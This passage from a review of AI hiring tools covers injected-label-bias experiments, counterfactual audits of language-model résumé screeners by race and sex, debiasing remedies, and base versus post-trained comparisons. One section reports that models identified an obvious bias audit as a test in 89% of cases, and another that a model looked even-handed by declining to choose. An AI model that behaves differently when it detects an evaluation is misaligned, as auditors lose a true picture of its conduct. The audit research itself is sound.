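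## Experiments that add a known bias to past decisions

A counterfactual audit can show that a model responds to signs of an applicant's sex, but not whether it learned to do so from biased labels. An employer's records can't establish this either. If recruiters gave women lower marks than men, nobody can tell from the records how much of the difference was due to prejudice, because the records don't include the mark each applicant deserved.

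Some researchers create the bias themselves. They take a set of scores, treat them as correct, lower one group's scores by a chosen amount, and train a model on the changed scores. Since they know every score before and after the change, they can measure how much of the bias reaches the model and how many good applicants the model rejects because of it.

### FairCVtest: invented résumés with a penalty for women

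*Bias in Multimodal AI* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2020) introduced FairCVtest, an early test of this kind. The researchers generated 24,000 fictitious résumés, half of them for women, each with 12 qualifications such as education, experience and languages. Each résumé's score was a weighted sum of its qualifications plus a little random noise, and a recruitment expert advised on the weights. The researchers then applied a penalty to women's scores, trained small neural networks, and had each network pick the best 100 of 4,800 new résumés.

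| Scores used in training | Information about sex | Women in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | Sex given | 49 |
| Penalised | Sex given | 13 |
| Penalised | None | 50 |
| Penalised | Face photo only | 23 |

Hiding applicants' sex removed the bias completely here because the invented qualifications contained no information about it. Adding a photo brought most of the bias back, even though the software that turned photos into numbers had learned only to recognise faces, not to tell men from women.

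Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, repeated the test with short biographies instead of photos. They used BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, to turn the text into numbers. Women made up just over half of the top 500 when the training scores were fair, but 31% with BERT and 33% with RoBERTa when the scores were penalised. The penalised scores also gave the employer a weaker shortlist. With BERT, it contained 71% of the truly best candidates, compared with 78% when the scores were fair.

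In real résumés, unlike these, men and women may differ in their qualifications, and those differences affect both what a model learns and which remedies work.

### Real applications with an artificial advantage for men

Isley and colleagues ran the experiment on 1,112 real applications to a large master's programme in public policy. Each application included a résumé, transcripts, essays and three letters of recommendation. Admissions officers had given every applicant a score from 4 to 20, and most scores were between 10 and 17.

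The researchers treated the officers' scores as the truth. They then added a random amount averaging b points to each man's score and subtracted a random amount averaging b points from each woman's. With b = 1, for example, the new scores favoured men by two points on average. They varied b from 0 to 2.5.

The researchers turned each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. Each application became a list of about 1,000 numbers, with no column for sex. The model was a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted by a method that keeps the weights small. It scored only applicants who were not in the training data.

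### How much of the bias reaches the scores

Isley and colleagues derived a formula for the share of the bias that gets through. Let Y be an applicant's true score and B the bias added to it, so that the label is Y + B. An ideal model gives application x the average label of all applicants with the same features:

ν(x) = E[Y + B | features of x]

The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so this score has two parts. One is μ(x), the average true score of applicants with those features. The other is their average bias. Suppose the bias averages β_m for men and β_f for women and is otherwise unrelated to what is in the application. If π(x) is the share of men among applicants with those features, their average bias is

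β_m π(x) + β_f (1 − π(x)) = β_f + (β_m − β_f) π(x)

An audit compares the male version of an application, T(X, m), with the female version, T(X, f). Subtracting one score from the other cancels the lone β_f and leaves

gap(ν) = gap(μ) + (β_m − β_f) × E[π(T(X, m)) − π(T(X, f))]

The model's audit gap equals the gap it would have had with true labels, plus the difference in label bias between the sexes multiplied by how strongly the features reveal sex. This last factor ranges from 0, when the features reveal nothing about sex and none of the added bias appears in the audit, to 1, when they reveal sex perfectly and all of it appears.

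For the text embeddings, the revealing term was 0.91. Editing an application to look like a man's instead of a woman's raised the estimated probability that a man wrote it by 91 percentage points on average. With true labels, the gap was −0.64 (give or take 0.56), so the model slightly favoured women. When b = 1, β_m is 1 and β_f is −1, which gives

gap = −0.64 + (1 − (−1)) × 0.91 = −0.64 + 1.82 = 1.18

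The same applicant would score about 1.2 points higher as a man. At b = 2.5, the formula gives a gap of 3.9 points. The measured gaps followed these predictions closely because, in the type of model that Isley and colleagues used, fitting the biased labels is equivalent to fitting the true scores and the bias separately and adding the results. The match was looser with random forests, which lack this property.

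The formula also shows how an audit could miss biased labels. At b = 0.35, the added bias contributes 0.64 points, which cancels the model's original tilt towards women. An auditor would find no gap, even though the labels favour men by 0.7 points.

### Identifying sex and revealing it

Isley and colleagues also trained a model to predict each applicant's sex from the embeddings. They measured its accuracy by AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen man's application as more likely to come from a man than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives an AUC of 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. The model's AUC was 99.6%, so it would rank about four pairs in a thousand the wrong way round.

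The AUC and the revealing term measure different things. A model that gave every man a 51% chance of being male and every woman 49% would have an AUC of 100% but pass on very little bias, because the probabilities hardly differ. In a check with embeddings from an open-source model, the AUC was 98.2%, almost as high as before, but the revealing term was only 0.67. At b = 1, the added bias would then contribute 1.34 points to the audit gap instead of 1.82. A developer who wants to know how much bias a model will absorb should therefore calculate the revealing term rather than rely on the AUC.

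### Who would get a place

Isley and colleagues next imagined a programme that admits the top fifth of applicants by predicted score. As b increased, the share of women admitted fell steeply, and at b = 2.5 almost none were admitted. The average true score of those admitted also fell, because weaker men replaced stronger women. For example, at b = 2.5, a man with a true score of 12 gets a label of 14.5 on average, while a woman with a true score of 15 gets 12.5.

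A bias of b = 2.5 is extreme, because it puts five points between equally good men and women on a scale where most applicants fall within seven points of each other. The result shows how far a model's predictions will follow its labels, but it is weak evidence of how much damage ordinary prejudice would do.

A standard hold-out test would have missed the problem, because the held-out labels contain the same bias. The text-based models predicted the biased labels more accurately than a model limited to the officers' own criteria, but predicted the true scores less accurately.

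In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) explain how extra information can do harm. Two people may have the same arrest record while only one of them lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained to predict arrests will give that person a higher risk score because of the neighbourhood, which makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

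Their rule is to leave out a feature if, among otherwise similar people, it correlates with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. The rule is hard to apply because developers rarely have the true outcome, so they have to make assumptions about how the label went wrong.

### An audit gap with fair labels

The gap of −0.64 appeared before the researchers had added any advantage for men. The admissions officers did not seem to have caused it by favouring women. Among applicants who were similar on the officers' criteria, the officers scored men 0.17 points higher than women, a difference small enough to be chance. Isley and colleagues conclude that the gap came from the embeddings, which failed to capture some of the facts behind the officers' scores.

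A model can predict higher ratings for men than for women even when every past rating was fair. Suppose a firm rates programmers at 60 if they have at least five years of experience and at 50 otherwise. If 60% of the men and 40% of the women have that much experience, men average 56 and women 54. A model that can detect sex but has no data on experience will make the best predictions by giving each man 56 and each woman 54, so an audit will find a gap of two points. If experience were added to the data, sex would no longer help the model predict ratings, and the gap would disappear.

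For a model that is a weighted sum, the general result is

gap = s₁α₁ + s₂α₂ + …

where each s is the average change in a feature when an auditor switches an application from female to male, and each α is the weight that best predicts the true score. In the example, the only feature is sex. Switching it changes the feature by 1, and its weight is 2. Including a job-relevant fact that was missing can change the other weights, and with them the gap.

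Missing features, rather than biased hiring data, could explain the penalty that Amazon's recruiting tool reportedly put on the word "women's". The first version of the paper by Isley and colleagues, from May 2026, attributed the penalty to bias in Amazon's hiring data. Their December revision added the result that missing features can produce the same penalty without biased data. The tool reportedly gave little weight to common programming skills, so it may have had no good measure of how well somebody programmed. If the men who applied had more programming practice on average, the tool could have penalized words typical of women's résumés even if Amazon had judged everyone fairly.

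The penalty would still have been unfair to individuals, since a woman with ten years' practice would lose points because other women had less. But correcting it would require more data about applicants, whereas correcting biased labels requires better labels. Amazon could have tested the missing-feature explanation by adding a good measure of skill, retraining the models and checking whether the penalty shrank. Nobody outside the company has the data to do this, and the Reuters report doesn't support one explanation over the other.

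### Four remedies

Isley and colleagues compared several ways to keep the added bias out of a model's scores.

| Remedy | AUC for predicting sex | Audit gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | Grows with b |
| Delete the signs of sex | 81.3% | Zero by design |
| Remove all group information | 50% is the aim | Moderate |
| Average the scores of both versions | 99.6% (same features) | Zero by design |
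| Score only on expert criteria | 61.7% | Close to zero |

**Deleting the signs of sex.** The researchers replaced names with placeholders and words such as "he" and "she" with "they". This guarantees that the audit will find no gap, but it leaves traces of sex that the model can use. Applying the formula to the actual men and women in the pool, instead of to edited copies, shows the effect of these traces. Suppose the estimated chance of being male, based on the traces, averages 65% for men and 35% for women, which is roughly what an AUC of 81% implies in a balanced pool. At b = 1, the added bias still puts men 2 × 0.30 = 0.6 points ahead on average.

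Real résumés contain similar traces. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied 709,000 résumés sent to eight US technology firms. They matched men and women with similar skills, education and experience, and deleted names, gendered words and hobbies. A language model could still predict an applicant's sex with an AUC of 0.82.

They then deleted the words that best predicted sex, up to 40,000 of them. This lowered the AUC for predicting sex to 0.54, but a model that predicted callbacks began to perform worse once that AUC fell below about 0.7. The 0.54 also overstates how well the deletions hid sex, because they didn't retrain the model that predicted sex after each deletion. A retrained model might have used other clues.

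**Removing all group information.** Developers can instead adjust the embeddings mathematically until they are unrelated to sex. If this succeeds completely, women's share of the places will equal their share of the applicants, whatever their qualifications. For example, if women are 40% of applicants, they will get 40% of the places even if their qualifications merit 55%. In the experiment, this method produced a weaker class than the expert criteria did, which Isley and colleagues attribute to the method ignoring real differences between male and female applicants. They add that US law might treat it as illegal balancing by sex.

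This drawback can't show up in FairCVtest, because its men and women are equally qualified by design. Removing information about sex from its photos restored a 50–50 split, but results on its résumés vary. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) tried adversarial training on them, in which one part of a network learns to guess sex while the rest learns to prevent it. With the same OpenAI embeddings that Isley and colleagues used, the untreated model's top 100 included 47% of the best women and 96% of the best men. Adversarial training raised the women's figure only to 57%. Deleting the obvious signs of sex raised it to 71%, while the men's figure fell to 86%.

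In the 2025 test with biographies, by contrast, the results for adversarial training were mixed. Using BERT, Peña and colleagues found that women made up 46% of the shortlist after adversarial training and 49% after masking revealing words. But the shortlist included 83% of the best candidates after adversarial training and 75% after masking, so neither method is reliably better, even on one set of invented résumés.

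**Averaging over both versions.** A developer can leave the model unchanged, score the male and female versions of each application, and use the average. Both versions then get the same score, so the audit gap disappears. In the master's data, this generally worked better than deletion or mathematical removal. One likely reason is that a model trained with names and pronouns learns most of the bias through them and relies less on subtler clues, so averaging over the two versions removes most of it.

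Averaging also removes advantages that a group deserves. With true labels, the model gave women about 0.64 points for signs of being female, and these points seem to have stood in for good qualifications that the embeddings missed. Averaging removed the points, and the resulting class had substantially fewer women and weaker academic preparation than the one selected on expert criteria.

**Scoring only on expert criteria.** Isley and colleagues worked with the admissions staff to list 396 criteria that officers look for. Most came from transcripts, such as grades in calculus, and the rest from letters, essays and résumés. A language model extracted this information from each application, and the scoring model used it instead of the embeddings. The scoring model's audit gap stayed close to zero at every level of b, and it selected the strongest and most balanced classes by the officers' original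 scores. The bias returned when the researchers combined the criteria with the embeddings.

The comparison is somewhat biased towards this remedy, because the officers' scoring guide shaped both the criteria and the scores that counted as true, and because the researchers revised the criteria when early results differed sharply from the officers' judgments. A separate check on students who enrolled in 2024 is more convincing. The researchers replaced the officers' scores with first-year grades in core quantitative courses, then raised the men's grades and lowered the women's. Models using the criteria still picked students with better unaltered grades than the text-based models did. But this check covers only people the programme admitted, so it can't show how rejected applicants would have done.

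Expert criteria do not protect against a bias about one of the criteria. In another test, the researchers gave the advantage to business, economics and engineering graduates, most of whom were men. Degree subject was one of the criteria, so the model learned to overvalue those degrees. It still selected more women than the text-based model, and an audit that changed names and pronouns found almost no gap. But the quality of the class fell as the advantage grew, eventually below that of the text-based model's class. An employer whose recruiters overrate a certain university would have the same problem if it used "university attended" as a criterion.

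### From admissions to hiring

Isley and colleagues studied a single master's programme, whose officers followed a detailed scoring guide and could explain what they valued. Many employers have no such guide, so they would find it harder to list their criteria. Isley and colleagues expect similar results wherever experts can state their criteria clearly, including in hiring, but they haven't tested this. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) has since added a known bias to preference labels for language models.

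The programme also had a score for every applicant, whereas employers have performance ratings only for the people they hired, and the missing ratings can lead to bias reversal. The experiment is therefore a guide to models trained on recruiters' decisions or marks, but not to models trained on later job performance.

The artificial bias was also simpler than real prejudice. It lowered women's scores by the same average amount, whatever they had written. A real recruiter might penalise women who apply for engineering jobs but not those who apply for marketing jobs, or might treat mothers worse than other women. The formula doesn't cover such cases because its penalty depends only on sex. A model could learn a penalty for mothers from mentions of children or parental leave, and an audit that swapped names and pronouns would miss most of it.

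When the bias affects a whole group equally, the revealing term is useful even to an employer that doesn't know how prejudiced its recruiters were. To calculate it, the employer needs past applicants' sex and edited copies of their applications, but doesn't need to judge anyone's quality. If the term is 0.91, 91% of any such bias in the labels will show up in the model's audit gap.

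## What audits of language models have found

Outsiders rarely know which labels a general-purpose language model was trained on, so researchers who study these models as screeners have mostly run counterfactual audits on the finished models. Human recruiters, who serve as the benchmark, have repeatedly favoured white names over Black ones in US field experiments, so a model that had learned employers' habits should favour white names too. Employers' preferences between men and women are a poorer benchmark because they vary more from job to job.

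### Race: one old model and thirteen newer ones

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers on their 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. They chose the jobs to resemble those at large firms in an earlier field experiment, in which human recruiters had favoured white names by 1.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured them by 2.1 points.

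No later model significantly favoured white names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points. Another two favoured them by about 0.4 points, which could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. The remaining four showed no clear gap.

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the largest gap, advancing Black candidates 3.0 points more often than white candidates. The name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. The gap implies that it advanced only the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs, and that in the other 1,460 or so it rejected a Black candidate whom it would have advanced under a white name.

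Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between older and newer models, but they include only one older model. Other audits of models from that period have found results in both directions.

The best-known result in favour of white names comes from Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They tested three models that produce embeddings rather than written answers. They added names to 554 résumés, compared these with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations, and kept the 10% of résumés most similar to each description. White names did significantly better in 85% of the tests and Black names in 9%. White men came out ahead of Black men in all 27 comparisons between them. These percentages show how often a gap was statistically significant, not how large it was.

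The result also depended on how common the names were. Wilson and Caliskan had chosen white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large body of text as the Black names, roughly matching the two groups' shares of the US population. When they used white names as rare as the Black names, Black names did better in 52% of tests and white names in 22%. The models may have favored common names more than white ones, which would still put real applicants with rare names at a disadvantage.

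Wilson and Caliskan also checked whether the models favoured whichever group already dominates an occupation, and found no such pattern. Female names did better for some jobs in engineering, where women are 15% of workers, but not in human resources, where they are 77%. This is evidence that these three models do not simply favour people who resemble the existing workforce.

In the same year, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, found the opposite pattern in eight models that generate text, including GPT-3.5. They used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, and asked the models for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. The models generally rated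 Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than white applicants. Because the district is unusually diverse, the researchers tested GPT-3.5 again after substituting a mostly white district in West Virginia, and found similar results.

An, Huang and colleagues found bias that depended on both race and sex in an experiment published in *PNAS Nexus* and summarised in VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). They invented about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned qualifications and had five models score them from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. If the researchers had compared only race, they would have found Black applicants 0.07 points behind and could easily have missed the penalty for Black men.

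If an employer advanced everyone GPT-3.5 scored at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimate that Black men's chance of passing would fall by 1.4 percentage points and Black women's would rise by 1.7. GPT-3.5 followed the old pattern of discrimination for Black men but reversed it for Black women. All five models tested favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

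### Women get more interviews, men get higher salary estimates

When auditors ask language models whom to interview or how highly to rate a candidate, the models now mostly favour women. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, but ten of the twelve later models with results for sex favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry.

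Salary estimates, by contrast, have favored men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models read every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. When instructed to consider the whole profile, every model, in both roles, estimated salaries 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men. Estimates were also higher for men within every racial group. Differences between racial groups varied by model.

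The versions differed in more than names and pronouns. One woman was described as an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while her male counterpart was "technical" and a "technical lead". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on 300 résumés, in which they swapped the men's and women's descriptions. For DeepSeek in the recruiter's role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.5% and the men's descriptions raised it by another 1.0%, accounting for the full 2.5% gap. The descriptions affected the estimates of all four models. The name, title and pronouns had a clear effect on three of the four in the recruiter's role, but on only one in the expert's role.

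A recruiter could reasonably treat "technical lead" as a qualification, so part of the gap may have nothing to do with sex. The rest is compatible with models favouring women for interviews. A model asked for a salary may predict what such a person earns, and women often earn less than comparable men, whereas an interview decision calls for a judgment of merit. An employer who based offers on the salary estimates would perpetuate the existing pay gap, even if the model had forecast the market accurately.

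### Four audits of GPT-3.5

Four of these audits included GPT-3.5 and reached different verdicts on it.

| Audit | Requested answer | Result by race | Result by sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Interview, yes or no | Favours white names | Favours men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rating from 1 to 5 | Favours minorities | Favours women |
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Penalises Black men, favours Black women | Favours women |
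| Keita and colleagues | Salary estimate | Varies among six groups | Favours men |

OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times, so the researchers may not have tested the same version. The applications and instructions also differed. Gaebler and colleagues supplied interview transcripts and had the model summarise each candidate before rating them, while Gao and colleagues supplied a short profile and allowed a one-word answer. No two of these audits differ in only one of these ways, so nobody can tell which difference reversed the result.

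According to Keita and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding realistic details to the prompt produced differences of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates, in favour of Black and female candidates. Simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent these differences. An audit that uses a prompt without such details may therefore understate the gap in a working system.

Some disagreement among audits is probably due to chance. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of hiring tools and found that 75% of the evaluations reported no estimate of variability. An auditor who compares many groups and models will also find some large gaps by chance. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests covering hiring, lending and medical triage, only four of 34 results remained significant after correction for the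 number of comparisons.

A model can also give different answers to the same request. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite a study in which medical models did this in 2.5% to 24% of repeated requests. Auditors can measure the problem by submitting each résumé twice. Gao and colleagues turned off the random element, but that doesn't guarantee identical output, so some of the 15% of pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers may be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the 3-point tilt towards Black names, because it should favour each group about equally often.

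### Rating against ranking

An employer can ask a model to rate applicants one at a time or to rank several side by side. In a study of charitable aid, Lukk (2026) found that the same models favoured minority claimants when rating them but penalised some minority groups when ranking them. If that were true in general, the format of the question could explain much of the disagreement between audits.

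Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested how names affect models' judgments in hiring, lending and medical triage, and chose their main tests before collecting data. They used 12 profiles in each field, each under 40 different names. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked candidates in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing.

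The reversal did not appear either. In hiring, Black names gained 0.05 points on the five-point rating scale, half the advantage in the charity study. Their gain of 0.03 places in the rankings was indistinguishable from zero. A larger follow-up found that any ranking penalty for Black applicants in hiring was below 0.052 places. The results for lending and triage were less precise and do not rule out a penalty as large as the one Lukk found.

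Vohra and Ravikiran pooled all five models, so their null result does not rule out small gaps in individual models. Gao and colleagues found a 1.0-point advantage for Black names in Qwen3.5-397B, one of the five. If the other four had no gap, the pooled gap in interview decisions would be about 0.2 points, which Vohra and Ravikiran's data do not rule out.

A candidate's place in the list mattered at least as much as race. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial difference in the rankings, although the data can't establish that the effect of list order is larger. An employer can prevent this effect from harming any group by shuffling the candidates. If they are listed in order of application, any group that tends to apply early benefits.

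Vohra and Ravikiran also found that models usually detect an obvious audit. When four candidates had the same profile under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked separately what the request was for, the models described it as a test of bias or fairness in 89% of cases. The researchers therefore disguised the main ranking test by varying the candidates' quality. They placed each race equally often at each level of quality and each position in the list. The models then mentioned a fairness test without being asked only 2% of the time. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties in the first test don't prove that models suppress a racial preference when they detect a test.

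The models in that experiment could declare a tie. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models with and without that option, using pairs of résumés that differed only in a section on activities and interests. When ties were allowed, seven of the models declared one in at least 94% of comparisons. When ties were forbidden, the models overwhelmingly picked whichever résumé came first. They then selected minority applicants at 0.39 times the rate of applicants of English-speaking "Anglo" background, less than half the ratio the four-fifths rule requires.

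Forcing a model to choose between résumés can exaggerate a trivial difference. Suppose a model would score a résumé from one group 80.0 and a résumé from another group 79.9. An audit that compares ratings would find a gap of 0.1 points. If the model has to choose between the two, it picks the higher-scoring résumé every time, so the first group's selection rate is 100% and the second's is zero.

Chen and Xiao regard the 0.39 ratio as an artefact of the audit, which is right if the aim is to measure how differently a model assesses two groups. But an employer with one place left on a shortlist also has to break ties, and if the software consistently favours one group when it does so, applicants from the other group are actually rejected. Employers can avoid this by letting the software report ties and choosing between the tied applicants at random.

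### Background in résumés without names

Chen and Xiao mainly asked whether removing names hides an applicant's background. Some public employers already remove names and nationality before screening. Earlier work had suggested that most of the remaining clues to background come from the languages an applicant lists, so Chen and Xiao listed only English on every résumé.

Researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, varying only the closing section. The versions suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through cues ranging from explicit to subtle. The models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall and every time when the cues were explicit. With the subtlest cues, the best model succeeded 69% of the time and the worst 9%. Deleting names and languages from résumés would therefore still leave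 many applicants' backgrounds identifiable to the software.

However, the cues barely affected the models' assessments. When the models scored the résumés one at a time, any difference common to the minority groups was below 0.13 points out of 100. Such cues would help a model trained on biased decisions to predict those decisions, but they may not help a general-purpose model assess résumés.

The shortlisting test was less informative. Most of the models recommended every applicant, so their selection rates couldn't differ between groups.

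### Looking fair by not reading

A model that gave every résumé a score of 75 would pass any counterfactual audit but be useless for hiring. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience. Webster calls this problem the "Illusion of Neutrality".

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured competence and fairness together in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They used real job adverts to create two kinds of candidate pairs. In the first, one candidate had all the other's relevant qualifications plus one to three more. In the second, the candidates had equal qualifications but different signs of race or sex. They tested nine models, which could choose a candidate or decline to choose. The table gives results for four of the models on software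 engineering jobs.

| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |

Llama 3.3 70B looks even-handed in the last column, and it was also one of the four later models in which Gao and colleagues found no clear racial gap. But when candidates differed by one qualification, it chose the better one only about half the time. In nearly all the other cases it refused to choose, rather than picking the worse candidate. A model that often fails to distinguish between applicants will rarely show a gap between groups.

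This objection doesn't discredit every clean audit. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, GPT-5 usually found the better candidate, treated equally qualified candidates as equals, and showed negligible differences between groups when forced to choose. But the paper probably overstates how well models perform in practice, since accuracy fell by an average of nine percentage points on real résumés from an online forum.

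When models did choose between equally qualified candidates, they tended to favour women and Black applicants. When résumés mentioned race and sex explicitly, for example through an award from a professional association, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for the other groups.

### Text, post-training or prompt?

Models released since 2024 usually rate women slightly above equally qualified men. Many also favour Black applicants, but less consistently, and some of the newest show no clear racial gap. The older pattern of discrimination persists in some results. An and colleagues found lower scores for Black men, and Keita and colleagues found lower salary estimates for women.

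Several of the researchers suspect that post-training caused the tilt. Gao and colleagues suggest that the text used to train base models favours white applicants, that early corrections went too far, and that developers have since moved closer to neutrality. Gaebler and colleagues offer post-training as a hypothesis in the published version of their audit, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), but say that the cause is unclear. An and colleagues name both internet text and overcorrection as likely causes.

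An audit of the finished model can't distinguish between these explanations, because it measures only the combined effect of the base model and post-training. Suppose a base model favours white names by two points and post-training shifts it three points towards Black names. The audit would find a one-point advantage for Black names, the same result as if the base model had started with that advantage and post-training had changed nothing.

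Comparing older and newer models doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either, since developers also change the training text and the size of the model. Gao and colleagues found that the models that favoured Black names most also tended to favour women. A single correction for both race and sex could produce this pattern, but so could a change in the training text.

Auditors can test the effect of the prompt more easily than the effects of training because they control the prompt. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their request to GPT-3.5 and added an instruction to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and the tilt persisted. Vohra and Ravikiran also found no effect from rewording. The results of these two audits are therefore unlikely to depend on the exact phrasing, but the tests didn't include the realistic details that Karvonen and Marks added. To separate the effects of the training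 text from those of post-training, researchers need both the base model and the assistant built from it, and many developers release only the assistant.

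## Hiring preferences before and after post-training

Some developers, including Meta, Alibaba and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), publish both a base model and the assistant built from it, so researchers can compare the two. In hiring tests, base models already favour women slightly, and post-trained models usually favour them more. But base models respond so weakly to qualifications that the comparison is hard to interpret.

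### What models learn from text about occupations

Text contains a lot of information about who does which job. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) and Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) found that occupations whose word embeddings were closer to those of female words tended to employ a larger share of women. A screener that relied on these associations would favour whichever sex already dominates an occupation.

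In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) examined the training text of OLMo, a model whose developer, Ai2, publishes its data. They sampled documents mentioning each of 220 occupations and counted the male and female words in the same sentences. Female words were more common for only 28 occupations. Women's share differed from 50% by an average of 25 percentage points in the text and 35 points in the base model's output. The base model therefore exaggerated an imbalance that was already larger in the text than in the US workforce.

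Models pick up such associations early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in training. They used pairs of sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent, and measured the share of pairs in which a model gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability. In a small OLMo 2 model, this share rose fastest during the first 7% of pre-training. The model also tended to prefer a stereotype more strongly if its words appeared together more often in the training text.

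Post-training changed these scores little. The strength of stereotypes about professions rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers also scrambled the words that named a group, which weakened the stereotype, and then restored the stereotype by copying in the model's internal numbers from a run with those words intact. In the post-trained model, numbers from the base model restored it about as well as the model's own, so the internal associations apparently survived post-training.

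Yahia and colleagues conclude that debiasing must happen during pre-training to be effective. This goes further than their evidence, because they measured the probability of sentences, and a model can retain an association without using it to choose between applicants. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found signs of this in three small post-trained models. They compared the models' internal numbers for statements by experts and by novices, and used the difference as a scale of apparent expertise. Shifting one model's internal numbers up this scale raised the share of applicants it would hire from 50% to 75%, and shifting them down lowered it to 25%. Applicants' positions on the scale differed by race and sex, but their hiring rates did not differ significantly.

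This is weak evidence that hiring rates were equal, because Fuentes and Mueller used only 111 résumés for one IT job and could easily have missed a gap of two or three percentage points. The scale may not measure expertise well either, since one model often placed rejected applicants higher than accepted ones. Without the base models, nobody can tell whether the internal differences came from the training text.

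### Ten pairs of models

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026), Wang, Shen and Thaler ran the largest hiring test of base and post-trained models. They covered 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of US employment. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidate profiles from official data on the required skills, education and experience, and turned them into résumés. Each résumé had eight versions, one for every combination of sex, race (Black or white) and disability. A block of personal information stated these traits, so the test didn't depend on names.

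A model received a job description and two résumés from different profiles, and had to answer "1" or "2". Each model made 70,800 such choices. The researchers tested 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models. Ten of the post-trained models could be paired with a base version in the sample, and two of the ten shared the same base model.

Because the two candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, the researchers separated the effects with a regression:

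log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = β × (difference in group) + δ × (difference in qualifications) + λ × (difference in position)

β is the advantage of belonging to a group when qualifications and résumé order are equal. For women, β was 0.119 across the 20 post-trained models, which means the models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). They selected Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but the effect of disability varied between models and was clearly negative only on average.

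A 13% advantage means women would win about 53 of every 100 contests with otherwise identical men. Applying the same conversion to the ten pairs gives the effect of post-training.

| Contest between otherwise identical candidates | Won in base models | Won after post-training | Reported change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman against man | 50.6% | 53.2% | +396% |
| Black against white | 50.5% | 52.4% | +413% |
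| Disabled against non-disabled | 49.1% | 47.8% | Penalty up 152% |

The size of the effect also depended on whether the résumé listed work experience. Post-trained models selected disabled candidates 7% less often when it listed some and 11% less often when it listed none. Women's advantage fell from 15% to 10% when none was listed. Wang and colleagues compare this to employers who expect less of a group when they know little about a candidate.

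### Comparing the models with employers

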